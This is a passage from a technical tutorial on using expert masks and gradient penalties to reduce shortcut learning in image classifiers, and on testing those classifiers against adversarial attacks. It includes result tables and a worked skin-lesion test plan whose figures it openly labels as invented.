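| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
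| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

GradMask is another gradient penalty. Activation difference trains the network to keep its internal activations the same when the pixels outside the mask are scrambled. The last method trains only on copies with those pixels scrambled.

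For pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but predicted no better than guessing, so a developer choosing by heatmap would have picked the wrong network. Activation difference had the best AUC, though its overlap was slightly lower than that of ordinary training. The corrections could also do harm when there was no shortcut to remove. When the direction of the X-ray had no link to pneumonia, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76 and activation difference only 0.60.

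One likely reason is that a shortcut such as the contrast of an X-ray appears inside the mask as well as outside it, so a network can learn the shortcut there and still apply it to the whole picture. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts, so the link between heatmaps and accuracy may be stronger elsewhere. The link was strong in their artificial task, where the shortcut had a fixed place outside the mask. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few annotations were enough to improve accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds, which are another shortcut outside the object.

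### Testing resistance to attack

A test with the shortcut removed doesn't measure robustness to adversarial attacks, which needs its own test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises developers to try as hard as they can to break their own model.

Developers should first state what the attacker knows and how much the attacker can change the input, because "the network is robust" is too vague to disprove. They could instead claim that the network keeps at least 50% accuracy when an attacker who knows all its parameters changes each colour value by up to 8/255. A single attack within those limits that pushes accuracy below 50% would refute this claim.

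Testers should then adapt the attack to the defence. If experts marked the patches, the attacker knows this and can concentrate on the rest of the photograph. If a program rejects predictions whose reasons don't fit, as in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the attack has to change both the class and the reasons. Standard attacks often miss such weaknesses. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes how Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with attacks adapted to them.

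Some of the attacks should work without gradients, by changing the input and observing the network's output. They normally do worse than gradient-based attacks, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) answers the objection that such attacks are out of scope by pointing out that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them.

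AutoAttack is a good start because it combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. According to *Auto-ART*, when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it, they retested more than 50 defended models and found that accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, often by more than ten points. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so developers still need an attack designed for their own model.

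Carlini and colleagues also suggest simple checks. An attack with many steps should fool the network more often than one with a single step, and accuracy should keep falling as the limit on changes to the image rises. With no limit, accuracy should reach zero, since an attacker could turn every picture grey. Developers should also combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools the network on 30 of 100 images and another on 30 others, accuracy under attack is 40%, not 70%.

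Attacking the marked area, the unmarked area and the whole picture separately is a useful test of a network trained with masks. If only the marked area has become harder to attack, the network has learned to ignore what the expert marked, but an attacker can still use the rest of the picture. Rothberg and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How a gradient penalty can mislead a weak attack

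Many attacks follow the gradient, and a gradient penalty changes exactly that. Let $a$ be an attacker's change to an image, from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest change allowed in one direction. The network is right as long as the correct class has a positive lead over the others. Compare two networks with these leads:

$$m_1(a) = 1-3a, \qquad m_2(a) = 1+0.1a-3a^3$$

At the original image, where $a=0$, the first network's lead has a slope of −3 and the second's has a slope of 0.1. A penalty on the squared slope would be 9 for the first network and 0.01 for the second. But the attacker can push the first network's lead down to −2 and the second's to −1.9, both at $a=1$, so the two networks are almost equally easy to fool.

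A weak attack would miss this. Following the second network's slope means lowering $a$, but a single full step to −1 raises the lead to 3.9. Many small steps get stuck near $a=-0.1$, where the lead is still 0.99. Random starting points would help, because about 45% of them lead to $a=1$. An attack without gradients would only need to try $a=1$.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested whether this happens in real networks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks made changes of up to 8/255.

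| Network | Unaltered | One step | Many steps | No gradients | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Many-step adversarial training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |

The first network looks very robust against a one-step attack but isn't robust at all. Adversarial interpolation, a published defence, did well against three kinds of attack, including one that doesn't use gradients, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39%. So doing well against a single gradient-free attack doesn't rule out misleading gradients.

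The network with the gradient penalty does not show this problem. Its accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under the one-step attack, but the gap is about the same as for the network with many-step adversarial training. This supports Finlay and Oberman's claim that their penalty doesn't hide gradients, although the network here was not very robust. A penalty on only the pixels an expert has marked could behave differently, so developers should test whether it hides gradients.

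### A test plan for one model

Suppose developers have a skin classifier that relies on coloured patches. A dermatologist marks the patches in 500 training photographs, and the developers retrain the network with a gradient penalty on the marked pixels. They also train a control version with each mark moved to a random place in its photograph. They choose the penalty weight separately for each version and train five networks per version to see how much the results vary by chance.

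They paste patches into photographs of 800 cancers, use half to choose the penalty weights and keep the other half for the final test. They run the attacks on 400 photographs with patches, half of which show cancers, and each attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255. "All attacks" means AutoAttack plus attacks designed for this network, and a photograph counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. All the figures are invented.

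| Test | Before | Dermatologist's marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| Cancers, no patch | 80% | 79% | 76% |
| Cancers, patch pasted in | 20% | 68% | 31% |
| Harmless, no patch | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| Harmless, patch | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| Lesion only | 71% | 80% | 72% |
| Patch only (guessing gives 50%) | 95% | 58% | 88% |
| Share of heatmap on the lesion | 35% | 75% | 40% |
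| Photographs for the attacks, unaltered | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| One-step attack, whole photograph | 15% | 38% | 36% |
| All attacks, marked area | 45% | 76% | 50% |
| All attacks, unmarked area | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| All attacks, whole photograph | 0% | 4% | 5% |

Different patterns in such a table would justify different claims.

| Pattern | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Only the heatmap improves | The heatmap looks better |
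| Cancers with patches improve equally with both sets of marks | Retraining helped, but not because of the dermatologist |
| Cancers with patches improve much more with the dermatologist's marks, and other cancers do not get worse | The dermatologist's marks improved shift robustness |
| Accuracy rises under the one-step attack but not under all attacks | None about robustness to attack |
| Accuracy under all attacks on the whole photograph rises much more with the dermatologist's marks | The dermatologist's marks improved adversarial robustness up to 8/255 |

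In this example, the developers can claim better shift robustness for this shortcut. Accuracy on cancers with patches rose by 48 points with the dermatologist's marks and by 11 with random ones, so about 37 points of the gain depend on where the marks were. Accuracy on harmless lesions without patches rose too, so the network hasn't just started calling everything cancer. Its 58% result in the patch-only test means that it still uses the patch a little.

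The developers can't claim that the retrained network resists attacks. Against the one-step attack, it looks more than twice as robust as before, but random marks have nearly the same effect, and under the full set of attacks it classifies only 4% of the photographs correctly. The marked area did become harder to attack. Of the photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack, 95% were still classified correctly after changes to that area, up from 75%. That is further evidence that the network now mostly ignores patches, but an attacker would change the lesion instead. Even if accuracy had also risen when the attack could change the whole photograph, the developers would still have to compare their method with adversarial training, which doesn't need a dermatologist.
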